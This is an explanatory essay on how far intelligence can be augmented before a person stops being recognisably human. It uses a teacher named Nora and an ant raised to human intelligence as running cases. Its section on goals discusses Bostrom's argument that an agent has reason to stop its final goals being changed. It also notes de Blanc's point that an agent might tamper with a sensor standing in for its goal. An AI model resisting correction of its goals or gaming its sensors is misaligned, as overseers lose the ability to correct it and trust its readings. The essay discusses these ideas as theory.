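# How far human intelligence can be augmented before the person stops being recognisably human

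## What does "no longer recognisably human" mean?

Cognitive augmentation is any lasting change that makes a person better at learning, remembering, reasoning or planning. The change might come from a drug, an edited gene, a brain implant, or a machine that stays attached to its user. Radical augmentation takes a person well beyond what any human has been able to do. Much of the debate about both concerns safety and fairness. Another question is how much of a person's character, identity and ties to other people would survive a large rise in her intelligence. The same question applies to any creature, and its starkest version is a thought experiment in which an ant receives human-level intelligence.

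Writers disagree about what counts as augmentation. The philosophers Bostrom and Roache (2009), in *Smart Policy*, include anything that strengthens the mind's core capacities, whether inside the head or outside it, including education, caffeine and e-mail. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, separate true enhancements, which change how a person functions, from useful tools, which do not. A calculator, for example, gives its user the right product without making her better at multiplying. On the definition above, a borrowed calculator is not an augmentation, but a permanently attached machine may well be one. Philosophers disagree about when a tool becomes part of its user, and the question matters most when the added intelligence is itself a machine.

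### Five things a person might lose

Someone who fears that a greatly augmented woman would be "no longer recognisably human" could have any of five losses in mind. She might cease to exist, with somebody else in her place. She might leave the human species. She might live on without the kind of character that humans have. She might lose the links to her own future that make her care about it as hers. Or the people who knew her might no longer recognise her. These losses don't always occur together, and much confusion comes from arguing for one and concluding another.

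Numerical identity is being the same individual at two times, however much that individual has changed. A repainted bicycle is numerically the same bicycle, while two bicycles from the same production line are numerically different even if nobody can tell them apart. A man with advanced dementia may not know his wife and may swear at the nurses though he never used to swear, and his daughter may say that her father has gone. But the hospital still treats him as the same patient, and he is still married to his wife. On the ordinary view, he is the same individual, even though he is like a stranger to his family. Some theories of personal identity would dispute this, because they tie a person's survival to memory.

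Recognisability is whether those who knew the person before can still see that person in the one they now meet. The man with dementia has largely lost it. In the reverse case, someone is recognisable but is not the same person. If a machine scanned a woman as she slept and built an exact duplicate, memories included, her husband could have breakfast with the duplicate and notice nothing, even though the woman he married was still asleep. Familiarity is good evidence of identity in daily life only because nobody can yet duplicate people in this way.

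Character is what a creature values, how it tends to feel and act, and whom it is attached to. A human character falls within the wide range that people know from each other. A person's character can change almost completely and remain human. A girl of three wants to be carried, is afraid of the bath and cannot wait two minutes for anything. At forty she runs a department, swims before work and is saving for a house. The child and the adult share few traits, but they are the same individual, with a human character at both ages.

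Whether someone belongs to the human species depends on what kind of living thing she is, which is also distinct from her character. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke imagined a parrot that could hold a rational conversation, and thought it would be a person but not a human being. Most philosophers since have agreed with him, though *Could There Be A Superhuman Species?* (Oderberg 2014) rejects his verdict for reasons that bear directly on augmentation. If Locke is right, a creature outside the species could have much of the character that people value in each other.

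The remaining loss is of a person's stake in her own future. Psychological connectedness is the number and strength of the direct links between a person at two times: memories of the earlier stage, beliefs and desires carried over, and intentions formed then and acted on now. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness, which can join two stages that have almost no direct links. *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (Bostrom, 2008) describes the philosopher Walter Glannon's view that self-interest in the future depends on connectedness, and that a life of 200 years or more would therefore be undesirable. On this view, a man of thirty has no self-interested reason to care what happens to him at 200, because he has no plans that reach so far and the old man would remember nothing of being thirty.

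Bostrom doubts Glannon's factual claims, because people can have projects that would take centuries and the old often remember their youth well. He also points out that the same reasoning would make it undesirable for a small child to grow up. That seems a strong reply to Glannon's conclusion, but it doesn't refute the distinction. A woman assured that the individual who wakes up after the operation will be her could still want to know whether that individual will remember her sister's wedding or finish the book she has started writing.

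In ordinary talk, people mix these meanings together. Wilson's *Enhancement and Identity* distinguishes numerical identity from narrative identity, a person's own conception of who she is. Philosophers can easily separate the two, but other people tend not to. Wilson's explanation is that autobiographical memory supplies both the content of a person's self-concept and her sense of having continued to exist. Judgements about how human somebody is also depend partly on the traits that others see in her. So a brother who says "that isn't her any more" may mean that his sister's character has changed, and may also half believe that she is dead.

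### Posthuman, superhuman, or only abler?

"Posthuman" is the most widely used term for a radically augmented person, though Bostrom concedes that the word often causes more confusion than clarity. He defines a posthuman as a being with at least one posthuman capacity, meaning a general central capacity "greatly exceeding the maximum attainable by any current human being" without new technological means. He lists three general central capacities. Healthspan is the capacity to stay healthy, active and productive. Cognition covers memory, reasoning and attention, along with special faculties such as understanding music, humour or mathematics. Emotion is the capacity to enjoy life and to respond appropriately to events and other people.

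The definition compares a person with the best that any living human could manage, so a woman who went from average to brilliant would not be posthuman. Exceeding that limit in one capacity is enough. Somebody with an ordinary mind and sense of humour who was still in full health at 170 would count as posthuman, though any friends still alive would have no trouble recognising her. The man with dementia is hard to recognise but is not posthuman. Bostrom also discusses at length the separate question of whether becoming posthuman would be good. Agar (2010), in *Thoughts about our species' future*, sets nearly the same threshold for what he calls radical enhancement, and argues against such enhancement.

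Rueda (2022), in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, thinks it is biologically possible for people like this to form a new species, superior to ours. Biologists disagree about what a species is, but Rueda finds that definitions generally share three elements: common ancestry, a similar genome and the potential to interbreed. Genetic enhancement could affect the last two. Parents who chose heritable changes would pass them on, later generations would add more, and at some point enhanced and unenhanced people might no longer be able to have viable children together. The two populations would then be reproductively separate, which is a large part of what biologists mean by separate species. Rueda expects this to take a very long time.

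Oderberg argues that no engineered creature could ever be a superhuman of another species. He would classify living things by form, meaning their appearance, structure and characteristic function. Genes matter to him only for what they do, and ancestry hardly matters at all, just as chemists do not classify hydrogen by how it came into being after the Big Bang. On this view, humans are rational animals, which means living, sensing bodies with a capacity for abstract thought. That capacity brings language with it and makes life plans and morality possible. Oderberg accepts the odd consequence that Glog, an alien he invents with three heads full of liquid hydrogen and a body of clay, would be human if it could reason, and that Locke's parrot would be human too.

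The augmented person is an easier case than Glog. She knows more, or is stronger, and so has more rationality or more animality than other people. But Oderberg adopts the old scholastic maxim that no difference of degree can make a difference of species, so she remains a rational animal, and therefore human. To become something both higher and different in kind, she would have to lose her body and turn into something like an angel, or lose step-by-step reasoning as well and turn into God, and no technology will do either. Transferring her mind to a computer would not change her species either, because she would still need some sort of body to perceive and act.

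The conclusion follows from the premises, but most taxonomists would reject the premise about form, because they classify by descent. For them, an engineered lineage that could breed only within itself might be a new species even if its members looked and thought exactly like everyone else. The premise about degree, or at least its application, is also open to doubt. Oderberg treats greater intelligence as always a difference in degree, but human reason presumably grew, over many generations, out of something that was not yet reason. Anyone who thinks that small differences once added up to a difference in kind has some grounds to suspect that it could happen again.

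For a single living person, though, the rival views lead to the same answer. A taxonomist who classifies by descent will keep her in *Homo sapiens* whatever she has installed, because she cannot change her ancestry. Oderberg will keep her there because she still reasons. A test based only on interbreeding might exclude her, but it would also exclude everyone who cannot have children, which surely no one intends. Of the five losses, an augmented individual has least reason to fear leaving the species.

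Belonging to a different species may be the sense of "no longer recognisably human" that matters least. The philosopher John Harris, who favours enhancement, thinks a new species is possible and sees no distinctive ethical issue in it. Oderberg disagrees. He argues that if augmented people tried to dominate everyone else, and both groups were human, the result would be a civil war, and civil wars are usually crueller and leave deeper scars than wars against outsiders. But he allows that the combatants might not see each other as fellow humans, and then it would not feel like a civil war to them. The effect he describes therefore depends more on whether each side can recognise the other as human than on whether they belong to the same species.

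### Four steps, and a woman who is offered them

Amounts of augmentation need names. Four steps will do:

1. a small gain within the normal human range;
2. the level of the ablest humans;
3. as far above the ablest humans as humans are above chimpanzees;
4. as far above humans as humans are above ants.

These steps are only a rough guide for discussion, since nobody has established where one ends and the next begins. Bostrom's threshold for a posthuman mind lies somewhere between steps 2 and 3. Bostrom and Roache reported in 2009 that drugs and similar methods typically improved performance on some test task by 10–20%, and that it was unclear how far these improvements carried over to real work. Improvements of that kind amount to step 1 at most.

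The phrase "as far above" in steps 3 and 4 is a problem because intelligence has no agreed unit that applies across species. An IQ score compares a person only with other people who took the same kind of test, not with chimpanzees or ants. It also has no true zero, so someone who scores 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone who scores 70. Even among humans, Bostrom and Roache say, the scores measure general ability only "imperfectly".

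It is also unclear what a scale across species should measure. A scale based on brain weight would put chimpanzees fairly close to humans and ants very far away, while one based on grammatical sentences produced in the wild would put both chimpanzees and ants at zero. Performance on a single task is no better as a measure. Memory tricks can improve a person's score on a particular memorisation task by more than 1,000%, according to Bostrom and Roache, but learning them does not make the person ten times as intelligent. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was far better at chess than nearly every human but could not apply that ability to anything else. Erler and Müller class it as a narrow superintelligence. To be meaningful, the steps must measure ability across a broad range of problems.

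Oderberg's argument raises a deeper doubt about step 3. If abstract thought makes humans different in kind, the gap between a human and a chimpanzee is not a distance that could be covered a second time. Step 3 would require a second difference in kind, which he thinks no creature with a body could have. If human reason is a matter of degree, step 3 makes more sense, but there is still no unit to measure it in. The steps can still be ranked, since step 3 is a greater change than step 2, and step 4 a greater change than step 3. That ranking is enough to ask at which point each of the five losses becomes a serious worry.

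Nora is a teacher. She has a husband and a sister, and she loves novels. Someone offers her the four steps in turn, and she may stop at any of them.

At step 1 she would learn the names in a new class by lunchtime and finish her marking an hour sooner, which a better night's sleep might help her do just as well. None of the five losses seems to occur here.

Step 2 would put Nora level with the finest mathematicians and scholars alive. Plenty of them have spouses and sisters and read novels, so a human character is clearly possible at that level. It is less certain that Nora would keep her own character. In Bostrom's story about the early stages of becoming posthuman, when every capacity is still within the human range, the person stops spending weekends in the pub with old friends and finds new ones who can discuss weightier things. Bostrom presents this as an improvement, and it may be one,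 though the old friends might disagree. Nora's husband could feel that he has lost her at this step, well before anyone would call her posthuman.

At step 3, she would have thoughts her husband could not follow however patiently she explained them, much as a chimpanzee cannot follow her lessons. She might still enjoy his company and read novels, but it is unclear what she would get from the novels or whether she would want to keep teaching.

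Step 4 has no counterpart in human life. Bostrom's story stops long before it, at a 170th birthday party for someone who makes new kinds of art and speaks a language descended from English. He admits that we cannot imagine a posthuman life beyond such scenes. Nora would have to decide about the last offer without being able to picture what she was accepting.

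## What would be left of an ant that was given human-level intelligence?

Nora cannot see where step 4 would take her, but raising an ant to human intelligence would change it about as much as step 4 would change her, and humans know something about both the start and the end of the ant's change. Suppose an ordinary worker ant became as intelligent as an average person. How much of the ant would be left?

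It seems that hardly any of the ant would be left. This is uncomfortable for anyone who hopes to become a superintelligence, a mind that far outclasses the best human minds in nearly every field, because if so little of the ant would survive, it is hard to see why much of the human would.

### What an ant has to lose

An ant's brain contains well under a million neurons, while a human's contains tens of billions. An ant can still learn a route and find its way back to food, but it seems to lack any idea of itself as the one who learned the route.

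Ants rely on chemistry for much of their social life, telling nestmates from strangers by the mixture of waxy substances on their bodies. A newcomer can walk in if it has the colony's scent, but may be attacked immediately if it doesn't. A worker is therefore attached equally to any of the thousands of nestmates that carry the scent. If character includes attachment to particular individuals, such as Nora's to her husband and sister, the ant has very little of that part of character.

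An ant's habits depend on its role in the colony. In most species the queen lays the eggs and the workers, all female, do everything else. A worker's job depends partly on its size and age. Young workers often tend the brood inside the nest and forage when they are older, but a colony short of foragers can draw nurses into foraging early. An ant may therefore change most of what it does all day within a few weeks without becoming more intelligent, and the colony's needs determine much of whatever personality it has.

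Workers of many ant species will also sacrifice themselves to defend the nest. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ben Goertzel* (2020), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel gives ant colonies and beehives as cases where natural selection has acted strongly on whole groups. He thinks it has acted more on individuals in solitary animals such as big cats, with humans somewhere in between. Many biologists would instead explain the worker's sacrifice by kinship, since a worker that leaves no young can pass on its genes only through relatives. On either account, the worker's willingness to die comes from natural selection rather than from a decision that the colony is worth dying for.

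A single ant may not be the right thing to make intelligent. The forum exercise *Babble challenge 50 consequences of intelligent ant colonies* imagines a colony of about a million ants that is as intelligent as an average human, though no ant in it is intelligent. Each worker could then go on exactly as before, neither losing nor gaining anything, much as a neuron gains nothing when a person learns French. The single ant is the harder case, and the one that resembles Nora's.

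### Three ways to raise an ant

An ant could be given human-level intelligence in at least three quite different ways, and how much of the ant would be left depends on the method.

If the ant kept its old drives and gained a powerful ability to plan, it would still want the brood fed, the nest defended and strangers kept out. But it could now work out that the nest will flood in spring, that a rival colony is weakest at dawn, and that it would serve its own colony better by surviving today's skirmish to win next week's. Nearly all its behaviour would change, but it would still pursue the same goals for the benefit of the same creatures. The orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, implies that such a creature is possible.

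An ant's drives are hard to preserve because they are mostly responses to triggers. Suppose the ant used to carry away anything that smelled like a dead nestmate. The planner soon notices that a crumb can pick up the smell and that some corpses lack it. The old behaviour could be interpreted as removing a smell, removing corpses or keeping disease out of the nest, but the old ant never meant any of these. Either the designer beforehand or the new mind afterwards has to choose, and the choice adds something that was not in the ant. So even the version meant to preserve the drives has to reconstruct them in part.

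The colony might also suffer. Philosophy Now's *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* argues that the need for stable groups keeps intelligence fairly low almost everywhere in nature. A worker that can plan can presumably also question why only the queen should breed. If its drives were intact, though, it would have no motive to act on the thought. The danger to the colony comes from intelligence that weakens those drives, which would change more about the ant than its habits.

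In another version, a human-like brain replaces the ant's own, assuming it could fit, which it never would. Goertzel points out that human minds are very specialised, having evolved to steer a body around a world of solid objects and to talk with others doing the same. Such a brain would have its own desires, including one for conversation that nobody in the nest could satisfy. The scent of a nestmate would mean nothing to it unless the surgeon had adapted it to interpret the scent. Only the ant's body and its job would remain, so the result would be closer to a human trapped in an ant than to an ant that had become clever.

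The last version leaves the ant unchanged and connects it to an outside mind, so it is unclear whether the *ant* has become intelligent. If the mind only offers advice, the ant cannot understand the advice and behaves as before. If the mind controls the ant's legs, the ant's drives survive but no longer determine what it does. If the mind adopts the ant's drives as its own goals, the arrangement is much like the planner, except that part of the planning happens outside the body. The same problem arises when people connect themselves to machines, though a person can understand at least some of the advice.

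The other ants might not notice any of this, because they recognise nestmates by scent, and none of the three operations need alter it. Even the ant with the human-like brain could walk past the guards and be groomed by its sisters. It would stay recognisable more easily than an augmented human would, because its nestmates never knew it as an individual.

### Dogs, monkeys and mice

An ant is an extreme example. Philosophers who discuss raising animals to human intelligence usually have dogs and chimpanzees in mind, and these animals have more in them that could survive the change. An obvious objection is that raising a dog's intelligence this far would not help the dog, because it would replace the dog with a different, more intelligent being.

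The philosopher Jeff McMahan, in *On ‘Modal Personism’*, accepts the principle behind this objection. "Nothing that is not me can literally become me," he writes, referring to numerical identity, and he regards this as uncontroversial. He thinks the controversy is over what kind of thing an individual essentially is, which determines which changes it can survive. McMahan holds that people are essentially embodied minds. They can exist without being persons, which he defines as self-conscious and at least minimally rational beings, but not without the capacity for consciousness.

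He then imagines a gene sequence that makes new tissue grow slowly in a dog's brain, so that its abilities rise noticeably each month. Over several years the dog becomes a person, much as a human infant does, while remaining the same individual. On this view the identity objection fails for dogs, at least when the change is gradual, because the dog was already a conscious subject and never stopped existing.

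What McMahan's view implies for the ant depends on whether ants are conscious, which nobody knows. If they are, the same individual might survive a slow enough improvement to human-level intelligence. If they are not, there was never anyone in the ant to become intelligent. The mind that eventually emerged would be a new individual, however gradually its brain had grown, and the ant would only have been the place where it developed. The operation that swaps one brain for another looks fatal either way, since on this view the individual consists in its mind, which the operation removes.

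One might reply that an infant has the potential to become a person in itself, while a dog has that potential only because a scientist is ready to give it an injection. McMahan thinks this distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic potential is only a matter of degree. That seems right, since infants also need a great deal from outside before they can reason. But the difference in degree can be large: the dog would need extra brain tissue, while the ant would need almost an entire brain. After a certain point it becomes more natural to describe the operation as building a new mind than as enhancing the ant.

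An animal could remain the same individual after enhancement without benefiting from it. In *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (2009), McMahan argues that there is no significant reason to enhance an animal's mind for the animal's own sake. Rather like Glannon on very long lives, he discounts a creature's interest in a better future life when the mental links between the creature now and its later self are weak, whereas most people assume that the interest is as strong as the life is good. A dog asleep by the fire today has few such links to the person who will be reading novels in five years' time. That person will be the same individual and will enjoy the novels, but the dog today has almost no stake in them.

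The small monthly changes would link the sleeping dog to the reader of novels by an unbroken chain, but there would still be no direct connection between the two. McMahan thinks that a rise from very low to high capacities always involves substantial discontinuity between the two phases, whether it comes about through technology or ordinary growing up.

McMahan admits that the reasoning against a duty to enhance the dog has a highly counterintuitive implication for humans. A human foetus or adult with very limited cognitive capacities would also have only a weak interest in acquiring normal ones. He responds with an impersonal reason, that it is better for a life with normal capacities to be lived than a life with very limited ones, whoever lives it. But the same reason seems to favour giving the dog higher capacities too. McMahan rejects the reply that each species has its own proper level,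 and leaves the problem unresolved.

The discount may be open to dispute in the dog's case. A dog knows particular people and has a history with them, even if it could not recount it. A dog that slowly became a person might well remember the boy who used to throw the ball and still be glad to see him. McMahan counts links of this kind, and this one would be stronger than any an ant could have. How much of it would survive is partly a factual question that experiments could in principle address.

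Experiments are a very long way from giving an animal human-level intelligence. VICE's *If We Can Make Animals Smarter, Should We* describes scientists who put brain implants into monkeys that had taken a drug to mimic Alzheimer's disease, and then into monkeys that had not. The undrugged monkeys did much better on intelligence tests with the implants. The article also describes 2014 work at MIT on mice with a human gene, *FOXP2*, which researchers associate with learning and speech. These mice learned mazes faster than ordinary ones. On the four-step scale, both results are the animal equivalent of step 1.

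These experiments show that an animal can become a better learner without major replacement of its brain, but they provide little evidence about character. A monkey whose test score rose could still prefer the same companions or could lose interest in them, and the score would be the same either way. An experiment relevant to the ant would have to measure temperament and attachments before and after the change, and it would need a far larger gain in intelligence than anyone has produced.

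### From the ant to the human

Set out in steps, the argument that threatens humans runs as follows:

1. Almost nothing of an ant would survive a rise to human-level intelligence.
2. The rise from human to superintelligence is comparable.
3. So almost nothing of a human would survive it.

The claim that little of the ant would be left is true if its brain is replaced. It is much less true if the ant is given a planner, because it keeps its values and attachments, and it is false if a mind is attached to the ant, because it keeps everything. So the argument is at best an objection to some ways of becoming more intelligent. Someone who could choose would have a strong reason to avoid the one that resembles a brain transplant.

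The phrase "almost nothing" is also ambiguous. It could mean that little of the old ant is still there, or that the old ant makes up little of what is there now. A village swallowed by a growing city may keep every one of its houses and still be a hundredth of the city. The ant with the planner might likewise retain all its drives in a mind that is otherwise full of weather, geometry and military history. Someone who looks at that mind and sees no ant may only be noticing how much has been added. Addition alone can make someone hard to recognise, because old friends have to find what they knew among everything new, but character is threatened only when what was there before is destroyed.

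It is more disputed whether the gap between humans and a superintelligence is comparable to the gap between ants and humans. The physicist David Deutsch holds that humans are already universal explainers, meaning that a human could in principle come to understand anything that can be understood, given enough time and memory. Similarly, an old desktop computer can run any program that a supercomputer can, given enough time and storage. On this view, humans have crossed a threshold that ants have not, and a superintelligence would be on the same side of it as humans.

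*Why do people think humans are stupid*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, suggests that a superintelligence may be just an immensely smart human with faster processing, a much larger working memory and a longer attention span. The essay argues that once a mind is universal, "there's nowhere higher to jump to". It doubts that a superintelligence would be cognitively superior to a sufficiently enhanced emulation of a human brain, meaning a working copy of the brain in a computer. Some limits also apply to every mind, because there are problems that no computer can solve and others that none can solve efficiently.

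If this is right, the ant is a poor guide to human augmentation. It could not have understood its new life even in outline, whereas a human could understand some of what a superintelligence was doing and, with enough patience, perhaps any given part of it. The augmented mind could give the original human reasons for its choices, which nobody could do for an ant.

But "given enough time and memory" may hide most of the gap. Suppose that Nora thought a thousand times faster than her husband. A day would feel to her like nearly three years. If he took five seconds to ask what she wanted for dinner, the question would seem to her to last well over an hour. He could in principle understand all her thoughts, but they could hardly have a conversation unless she slowed herself down for it.

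Memory creates a similar problem. Nora's husband could check an argument with a million steps in a little under six years, at one step a minute for eight hours a day. He might then be able to certify that every step was sound and still have no idea why the conclusion was true, because he could never hold more than a few steps in mind at once. If Nora could hold them all, she would see why it was true. A defender of universality can fairly call this a difference of degree, though it may not feel like one to the husband. The discussion of *Why do people think humans are stupid* includes the concession that humans may be the dumbest universal learners there could be.

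Humans may also be less general than this suggests. Goertzel remarks that people are good at two-dimensional mazes, for which the brain has a built-in map, but would be very slow in a maze with 750 dimensions. This does not refute Deutsch, because people could still solve the maze eventually. It does suggest that what humans find intelligible depends a good deal on what their brains are built for. Goertzel also describes his two toy poodles watching him type. They may think he is exercising his fingers or guarding the monitor, and they have no way of finding out that he is writing to someone on the other side of the world. He suspects that people miss plenty of things in the same way, and it seems unlikely that they could be sure they don't.

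Philosophy Now's article takes the opposite view. It calls high intelligence like ours the product of a one-in-a-billion evolutionary event, and cites the biologist John Maynard Smith, who ranked human language among the eight great turning points in the history of life. But the rarity of a step is weak evidence that no further step exists. Rarity reflects how seldom natural selection produces something, and people have built things, such as radios, that no animal has evolved.

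McMahan gives a reason to think there could be a further step in kind. He imagines "supra-persons", who would be at step 3 or beyond. The philosopher Allen Buchanan objected that augmenting the capacities that make someone a person would produce only an enhanced person, with no higher moral status than before. McMahan suspects Buchanan is right about mere augmentation, but he thinks improving many capacities together could produce new ones, as seems to have happened with self-consciousness and the ability to act for reasons.

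He admits that it is difficult to imagine what would emerge. He suggests a kind of free will that most people believe they have but may not, and an ability to experience someone else's mental states directly while also reflecting on them from one's own point of view. He concedes that these speculations prove nothing, but they do make it harder to be confident that we have passed the last threshold. Still, the second ability would hardly cut Nora off from her husband. If she could feel his disappointment as he felt it, she might understand him better. However alien a new capacity is, it can leave old attachments in place or even strengthen them.

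The gap between an ant and a human may be comparable in size to the gap between a human and a greatly augmented human, but whether the two are comparable in kind remains open. Even if they were alike in both respects, it would not follow that as little of the human would survive, because how much of a creature survives surely depends on what it was like as well as on how far it rises. The ant had no life story for the larger mind to remember and no considered values for it to keep. It had never asked itself whether it was right to die for the colony, so it left no judgement on that question for the larger mind to respect or overturn.

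Unlike the ant, Nora has memories of her own life and opinions about her own desires. Goertzel lists the first of these, episodic memory, among the kinds of memory in the human brain. Nora's includes her wedding and the first class she taught badly. As for her desires, she would like to be less impatient, and she would not want to lose her sister for any amount of mathematics. A larger mind could take over these memories and opinions more or less as they are, because they already come with reasons and a history. It could learn from them what Nora had wanted, whereas somebody had to make up what the ant had wanted from its rule about corpses.

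Nora's reflections might look as crude from the top of step 4 as the smell of a nestmate looks to her now, but she could still keep them, as people keep childhood drawings they know are bad. A more serious worry is that Nora's richer character, which is her advantage over the ant, is also what she stands to lose. Replacing an ant's brain destroys very little of value, while the same operation on Nora might destroy forty years of marriage, teaching and novels. She has more that could survive and more that could be destroyed, and she cannot tell from the comparison with the ant which will happen.

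Goertzel would like to increase his intelligence greatly, but without risking his only self. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he would make several versions of himself. One would fuse its mind with something greater, and he thinks it would be interesting to find out whether that had any relevance to his human self. An ant does not have that option, and neither does a person who can be copied only in thought experiments.

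## Do a creature's goals and temperament survive a large rise in intelligence?

Before Nora accepts any of the offers, she would want to know what she will care about afterwards. Her goals are what she tries to bring about or protect, such as her sister's happiness. Her temperament is how she tends to feel and behave, such as how easily she worries or how soon she loses patience with a slow pupil. A rise in intelligence could change either one without the other. Philosophers have argued mostly about goals, and psychologists have measured temperament.

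### Why a more intelligent mind might keep its goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, and a final goal is something a creature wants for its own sake. The thesis implies that an ant could plan brilliantly and still want only what ants want, and that a superintelligence could care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind may have no room for complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

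The thesis concerns only which minds are possible. It implies that a mind at step 4 could love Nora's sister or be indifferent to her, so Nora can't use it to predict which. Another of Bostrom's arguments comes closer to a prediction. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason now to stop them from changing. If someone offered Nora a pill that would make her brilliant but indifferent to her sister, she would have a reason to refuse, because afterwards she would no longer be looking out for her sister. The argument covers only final goals, so it gives Nora no reason to keep trying to catch the 7.40 bus once she finds a faster way to school.

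Bostrom lists situations in which an agent might deliberately change even its final goals. It might make itself value keeping promises for their own sake, so that others will trust it. It might change its goals to satisfy others who want it to have different ones. It might have a goal about its own goals, as Nora does when she wishes she were less impatient. Or it might drop a goal that isn't worth the storage it takes up, because the situations it applies to almost never arise. He also notes that people often seem happy to let their values drift. Someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, predicting that they will come to love it for its own sake.

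The argument has a gap when applied to augmentation, because a mind can protect its goals only if it understands them and controls what happens to it. The ant does neither before the operation, and afterwards it would protect whatever goals the operation had left it with. Nora is better placed, since she can ask questions and refuse. But if her intelligence rose in a hundred small stages, she would protect the goals she had at each stage, including any that had shifted slightly since the one before.

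### Why better understanding might change them

The opposing view is that a mind can't keep the same goals once it understands far more. The most ambitious version is that moral facts exist, a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover them, and discovering them would motivate it to act on them. The planning ant would then realise that the rival colony's brood matters too, and would call off the dawn raid.

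One of Bostrom's replies draws on the philosopher David Hume, who thought that a belief, even about what is good, cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, the ant could learn everything there is to know about ethics and still attack. The orthogonality thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong, because the ant's old desires might be strong enough to override the new motive, or high intelligence might not bring the motivating beliefs with it. Bostrom also borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except for pain on future Tuesdays. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit argues that the preference is irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning around it, for example by scheduling all his dental work for Tuesdays.

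These replies succeed partly because Bostrom defines intelligence narrowly. Someone who expects a wiser Nora to have better values can accept them all and still say that wisdom involves more than planning. The online essay *arguing orthogonality published form* says that high intelligence doesn't seem to have much effect on people's ethics. This is some evidence against the idea that ability by itself leads everyone to the same values, at least within the human range.

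A more modest version of the opposing view doesn't depend on there being moral facts. Many desires rest on beliefs and fade when the person learns those beliefs are wrong. If Nora resents a colleague for blocking her promotion, and then learns that he argued for it, she will probably stop resenting him.

Human motives differ in how far they depend on beliefs. Hunger and pain hardly depend on them. A nutritionist who knows exactly why she craves sugar still craves it, and the orthogonality thesis fits motives like hers well. The opposing view fits grudges, superstitious fears and second-hand ambitions, because a more intelligent person would see through more of them. Love for a particular person is somewhere in between. Nora didn't come to love her sister by weighing evidence that her sister was exceptional, so learning that her sister is quite ordinary shouldn't end that love, though learning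 that her sister had stolen from their mother might. Nora would also try to protect this love, which she wouldn't do for a grudge. Some pleasures depend on ability. Children stop enjoying noughts and crosses once they can always force a draw, and Nora might stop enjoying most novels for a similar reason.

Values can also change without any new insight. The biologist Levin points out in *The Space Of Possible Minds* that puberty changes a person's brain and priorities. A fifteen-year-old boy does not become interested in girls through reasoning. An operation that altered Nora's brain as thoroughly could change her goals in the same way, and her present wish to keep them would not protect them once the operation had begun.

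### When the old concepts no longer fit

A creature may keep a goal but no longer know what would fulfil it, because its model of the world has changed. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is the model it uses to predict the results of its actions. De Blanc imagines an agent that wants to keep part of a room at a certain temperature and thinks of temperature as the movement of atoms. If someone replaces its classical physics with quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model at all, so the agent doesn't know which states of the world count as success.

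Designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal by what the agent senses, such as a thermometer reading. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the reading only stands in for what the designers care about, and the agent may tamper with it. Similarly, Nora wants her sister to be happy. She doesn't merely want to keep receiving cheerful messages.

His own method translates the goal from the old model to the new one. He considers models with a finite number of states. The agent never sees the state directly, but each action moves the world to a new state with certain probabilities, and each state produces certain sensations. The agent has a utility, a number for how good things are, for every state in the old model and for none in the new one. De Blanc constructs a function φ that takes each new state and gives the probability that it corresponds to each old state. The utility of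 a new state *s* is then the average utility of the old states *t*, weighted by those probabilities:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s)=\sum_t \varphi(t\mid s)\,U_{\text{old}}(t)$$

To find φ, de Blanc also constructs a second function, from the old states to the new ones, and adjusts both until each model can stand in for the other. Suppose the agent starts from a state in the new model, translates it into the old model, predicts there what a step to the left would do, and translates the answer back. The result should be close to the new model's direct prediction. The two models should also agree about what the agent will sense. He measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and a program searches for the two functions that minimise the total.

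De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end with the same end of the old corridor, the second square with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. It split the middle square almost equally between the old second and third. The right end therefore keeps a utility of 1 and every other square gets 0, as most people would expect.

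The result is less satisfactory if the example changes slightly. If the agent had wanted to stand on the third of the four squares, the same translation would give the fourth of the five squares a utility of 1 and the middle square about 0.5. The agent could act on those numbers, but they reflect how the models line up, and its original goal did not include being half on a square.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for this class of models, assumes that the agent's senses and limbs stay the same, and would take too much computation for a large model. But it is precise enough to try, at least informally, on the ant and on Nora.

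Suppose the ant's goal is to follow the trail, and its old model has two states, on the scent and off it, with utilities of 1 and 0. After its intelligence rises, the ant understands that nestmates lay scent on their way home from food and that the food may since have run out. Its new model has four states: on a trail that leads to food, on a trail that leads nowhere, off the trail beside food, and off the trail beside nothing. Both trails smell the same, and the old model didn't include food, so both match "on the scent" and get a utility of 1. Being off the trail beside food gets 0. The goal has survived the translation, and the highly intelligent ant would now rather follow a trail that leads nowhere than stand beside a pile of sugar. It could do even better by laying scent in a circle and walking round it for ever. Army ants sometimes die of exhaustion this way, following one another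 round in a ring.

Following a trail helps an ant find food, but the ant never had that aim in mind, just as it had no purpose in removing corpses. If it had wanted food all along, following the trail would have been a means of getting it, and the new mind could stop following the trail once it found a better route.

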